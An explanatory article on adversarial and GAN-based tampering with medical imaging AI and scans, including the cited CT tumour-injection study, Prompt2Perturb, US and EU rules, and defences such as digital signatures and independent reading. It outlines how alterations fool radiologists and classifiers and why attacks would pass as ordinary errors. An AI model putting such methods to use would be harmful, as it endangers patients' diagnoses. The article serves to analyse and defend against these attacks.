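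This case shows that a hospital can believe a connection is encrypted when it is not. It involved only one hospital, about seven years ago, so it does not establish how common the weakness is today.

The reading test used CT scans from a public lung cancer collection. One GAN added tumours and another removed them. For each change, the program cut out a small cube of the scan, blanked its centre and had the GAN fill the gap to match the surrounding tissue. Three radiologists with two, five and seven years of experience then diagnosed 80 scans without knowing that anyone had altered them. A lung cancer program that had won a public competition in 2017 analysed the same scans.

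| Scans | Result | Three radiologists | AI program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 with cancer added | Diagnosed as cancer | 89 of 90 readings | 30 of 30 |
| 30 with cancer removed | Diagnosed as healthy | 81 of 90 readings | 26 of 30 |
| 10 with real cancer | Diagnosed as cancer | 29 of 30 readings | 10 of 10 |
| 10 healthy | Diagnosed as healthy | 30 of 30 readings | 10 of 10 |

These counts come from the paper's detailed results, which do not fully match its text. In the detailed results, the radiologists called 90% of the patients healthy when their cancers had been removed from the images, but the introduction gives 94% and the results section 95.8%. The text also describes the AI program as completely fooled, although it still reported cancer in four of the 30 patients whose tumours the GAN had removed. These discrepancies do not change the main finding, because nearly all the alterations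 worked.

The radiologists then learned about the tampering and looked for it in 20 more scans. Knowing about it helped them with added tumours, for which the attack's success rate fell to 70% according to the results section, or 60% according to the introduction. It hardly helped with removed tumours, for which the rate stayed at about 90%. These percentages are rough because there were only five scans of each type.

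Mirsky and colleagues also tried a simpler method, in which a program pasted real tumours into healthy scans. One of the radiologists identified all ten of these fakes, but also called three of ten authentic scans fake. The researchers contrast this with their GAN, which they say succeeded nearly every time. That comparison is unfair because the radiologist was looking for tampering, whereas the readers behind the GAN's near-perfect result suspected nothing. The GAN's 60% to 70% success rate among informed readers is a fairer comparison, and it is still better than the result for pasted tumours.

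For breast ultrasound, the experiment is evidence about access and about how much doctors trust stored images, not evidence that Prompt2Perturb would work in a hospital. As with the altered mammograms of Zhou and colleagues, the AI program's "errors" were often reasonable readings of the altered scans. The researchers also never sent an altered patient scan through the hospital network to a radiologist, so nobody has tested the full sequence in one experiment.

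### Attacks that nobody would notice

Po-Hao Chen, who chairs the security committee of the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM), told Healthcare in Europe that there are no published data on successful attacks against radiology departments. He also said such attacks had increased exponentially since 2000, which is hard to check without those data. General healthcare figures are not enough to check it, because they mostly count ransomware and stolen records.

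The lack of published data is weak evidence that image tampering is rare, since a successful attack would look like an ordinary mistake. The breast ultrasound ensemble of Wu and colleagues missed about a third of malignant images at one outside hospital without any attack. At that rate, a hospital using similar software on 100 cancers a year would average about 33 misses. The yearly count would usually vary between 24 and 42 by chance, so five more misses caused by an attacker would not stand out.

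A hospital might also learn about a missed cancer only months later. Staff would probably blame the software or the quality of the scan, and they could not check for tampering unless someone had kept a trustworthy copy of the original. The FDA notes in its draft guidance that users may be less likely to notice a change in performance when a process is highly automated.

Monitoring of AI software is improving, but mainly for purposes other than detecting attacks. The American College of Radiology (ACR) runs Assess-AI, which The ICE Community describes as a registry that helps practices monitor and improve the performance of their AI software. Such a registry could show that a program became less accurate after a scanner upgrade, or that one hospital had unusually many errors. It would probably miss an attack on a single patient, because one wrong answer barely changes the average accuracy.

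### How doctors use approved software

The FDA has cleared several programs that assess breast lesions on ultrasound. With one of them, Koios DS, a doctor marks the lesion on the scan and the software returns an assessment aligned with the BI-RADS categories. The doctor then decides whether to recommend a biopsy, so an attacker would have to influence the doctor as well as the software, unless the doctor simply accepts the software's assessment.

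The FDA's draft guidance distinguishes testing a program alone from testing it together with a doctor. For software that helps doctors read images, the main evidence usually comes from a reader study, which compares doctors' performance with and without the program. These studies normally use unaltered scans. Repeating one with adversarial examples would show how often doctors reject the program's wrong answers, which matters more to patients than the classifier's success rate alone.

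Hospitals may not find any results on attacks in a product's documentation. The draft lists examples of performance measures for a device's label, including AUROC, sensitivity and specificity, but none measures errors under attack. A manufacturer could report all of them, with confidence intervals and results for each patient group, and the hospital would still not know whether anyone had tested the software with PGD.

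### Requirements in the United States

Binding US rules cover the cybersecurity of devices in general. Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress enacted in December 2022, sets requirements for "cyber devices", broadly those that contain software and can connect to the internet. Morgan Lewis' *From Vulnerability to Violation* (2025) explains that these requirements are binding because they are part of the statute. They include a plan for dealing with newly discovered vulnerabilities and a list of the device's software components, but neither requires a manufacturer to test its classifier on adversarial examples.

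FDA's guidance *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) explains how to meet the law. It covers device design, labelling and the security documents that manufacturers should submit before sale. It replaced a June 2025 version, but DLA Piper's *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance to align with quality management* (2026) describes the revision as "Level 2" guidance, a category for minor changes and clarifications. The FDA's recommendations are not binding, as Bloomberg Government's *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies* (2026) points out, but a company that ignores them may find it harder to get its product through review.

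The draft guidance on AI-enabled devices deals more directly with attacks on models. Hunton's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Managing Cybersecurity Risks Affecting AI-Enabled Devices* reports that it covers threats including data poisoning (corrupting the training data) and model theft. According to Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*, the FDA also recommends adversarial training, input checks and watermarking. Adversarial training defends against altered inputs, so the recommendations cover adversarial examples at least by implication.

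The draft also recommends testing how well a model performs under "reasonably foreseeable changes in input data", where the risk justifies it. Manufacturers could interpret this narrowly, as a new scanner or a noisier image, or more broadly to include deliberate attacks, which researchers have published against medical classifiers since at least 2018. Tests with random noise would satisfy only the narrow interpretation.

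Manufacturers can choose for now, because the document is a draft marked as not for implementation. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the FDA has made finalising it a top priority for fiscal 2027. The final version would still be guidance rather than law.

### Europe, technical standards and radiologists' own guidelines

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against inputs designed to make a model err ("adversarial examples or model evasion"). Diagnostic software generally counts as high-risk if European device law requires an independent body to assess it. These duties did not yet apply to medical devices in October 2026.

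Article 15 does not set a perturbation budget, a list of attacks or a minimum accuracy. A manufacturer might test a breast classifier only against FGSM, a relatively weak attack, and claim to have addressed the risk. How much protection the article gives patients will therefore depend on the technical standards and on how strictly assessors apply them.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. It classifies adversarial examples as "evasion", separate from attacks on training data and attacks that extract private information. The taxonomy does not set a test that devices must pass. It mainly gives manufacturers, hospitals and regulators a shared vocabulary, so that they can address evasion specifically in contracts and security reviews.

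*Protecting Radiology Data and Devices Against Cybersecurity Threats* (Chen, Desjardins and colleagues, 2025) provides guidelines for radiologists on the security of imaging systems as a whole, including access control and recovery after an attack. It is a joint white paper for the American College of Radiology (ACR) and the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM), and appeared online in August 2025. AuntMinnie's *White paper endorsed by ACR, SIIM stresses cybersecurity* reports that it is meant to replace a practice parameter, a professional guideline, from 2019.

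At the ACR's 2026 annual meeting, the college's council approved a separate ACR-SIIM guideline on the use of AI in imaging, according to The Cancer Letter's *American College of Radiology approves first ever Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial* (2026). Neither document is law, but hospitals can write such guidelines into their policies and purchasing contracts.

### Safeguards outside the classifier

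Hospitals can protect the image without changing the classifier. None of these safeguards covers the whole route from scanner to report.

| Safeguard | What it stops or reveals | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Signature at the scanner | Any later change to a saved image | Changes before signing; a false answer from the AI server |
| Encrypted connections | Changes to images on the network | Changes on the scanner, archive or workstation |
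| Access control | Outsiders without a valid account | Insiders with permission; stolen passwords |
| Logging | Who replaced an image and when, if someone checks | Administrators who can erase the log |
| Independent human reading | Wrong answers about images that keep their diagnosis | Convincing changes to the visible signs of disease |

A digital signature works in two steps. The scanner first runs the image through a hash function H, which turns a file of any size into a short string of digits. It then signs the result with a secret key that never leaves the scanner:

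h = H(x)  and  s = Sign(secret key, h).

The signature s accompanies the image. Before analysing an image x′, the AI software computes its hash H(x′) and uses the scanner's public key to check the hash against s. Changing even one pixel by one grey level changes the hash, so the check fails. The check would therefore detect Prompt2Perturb's small changes as reliably as a crude forgery.

Digitally signing scans would also weaken the ransom scheme, because a hospital could find the altered scans without paying. DICOM already supports signatures, and some archive suppliers offered them in 2019, but Mirsky and colleagues had never seen a hospital archive use them. They warn that administrators must also make sure viewing programs check the signatures.

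Routine changes, such as compression by an archive or an added measurement marker, make the signature check fail just as an attack would. The hospital could keep the signed original and give that version to the AI software, or have each approved program sign its own output. The second option works only if all those programs are secure.

A valid signature also doesn't rule out an attack made before the device signs the image. Finlayson and colleagues showed that a visible patch, placed anywhere on a medical image, could fool their classifiers. They point out that someone could attach such a patch to a camera lens, so the image would already be altered when the device computes its hash. The nearest equivalent in ultrasound is the liver experiment by Byra and colleagues, which changed the scanner's amplification and contrast. A scanner would sign the resulting image as authentic because nobody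 had altered it afterwards. Recording the settings with the image would at least let someone notice unusual values.

Fraud by a clinic is especially hard to prevent from inside, because the clinic controls its own passwords, archive and logs. A signature helps against such fraud only if the clinic's staff cannot use the scanner's secret key. Finlayson and colleagues suggest sending raw images to an independent organisation for analysis, so that neither the clinic nor the insurer handles them first. They compare this to the federal rules on how US laboratories handle patient samples, and admit that it would be very difficult to introduce across a whole healthcare system.

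Watermarking hides a signal in the image that tampering disrupts, and it can sometimes show which area changed. But it adds a little noise to every scan, which could interfere with diagnosis. Software can also look for traces of tampering in an unmarked image, and *Machine Learning based Medical Image Deepfake Detection* (2021) compares several such detectors. Methods designed for photographs may not work on medical scans. Mirsky and colleagues found that one method, which looks for a camera's characteristic noise, failed on CT scans because the scanner's image reconstruction alters the noise. Ultrasound scanners also process their signals heavily, so the same problem is likely.

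A doctor's reading protects patients best when the doctor forms an opinion before seeing the software's answer. Suppose a doctor finds 85 of 100 cancers alone, the software finds 87, and a suspicion from either leads to a biopsy. If their errors are independent, together they miss about two cancers. An attack that makes the software call every lesion benign raises this to 15, as many as the doctor would miss alone. But if the doctor sees the false answers first and dismisses a fifth of their correct suspicions, another 17 women with cancer go without a biopsy, for a total of 32.

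An advantage of ultrasound is that the sonographer sees the lesion live before any file exists to alter. Doctors also commonly guide a breast biopsy with live ultrasound, so someone will look at the real lesion again after a false "malignant" result, but usually not after a false "benign" one. A hospital could reduce the risk of missing a false "benign" result by having the sonographer record a first impression at the scanner and asking a radiologist to review any case in which the software disagrees.
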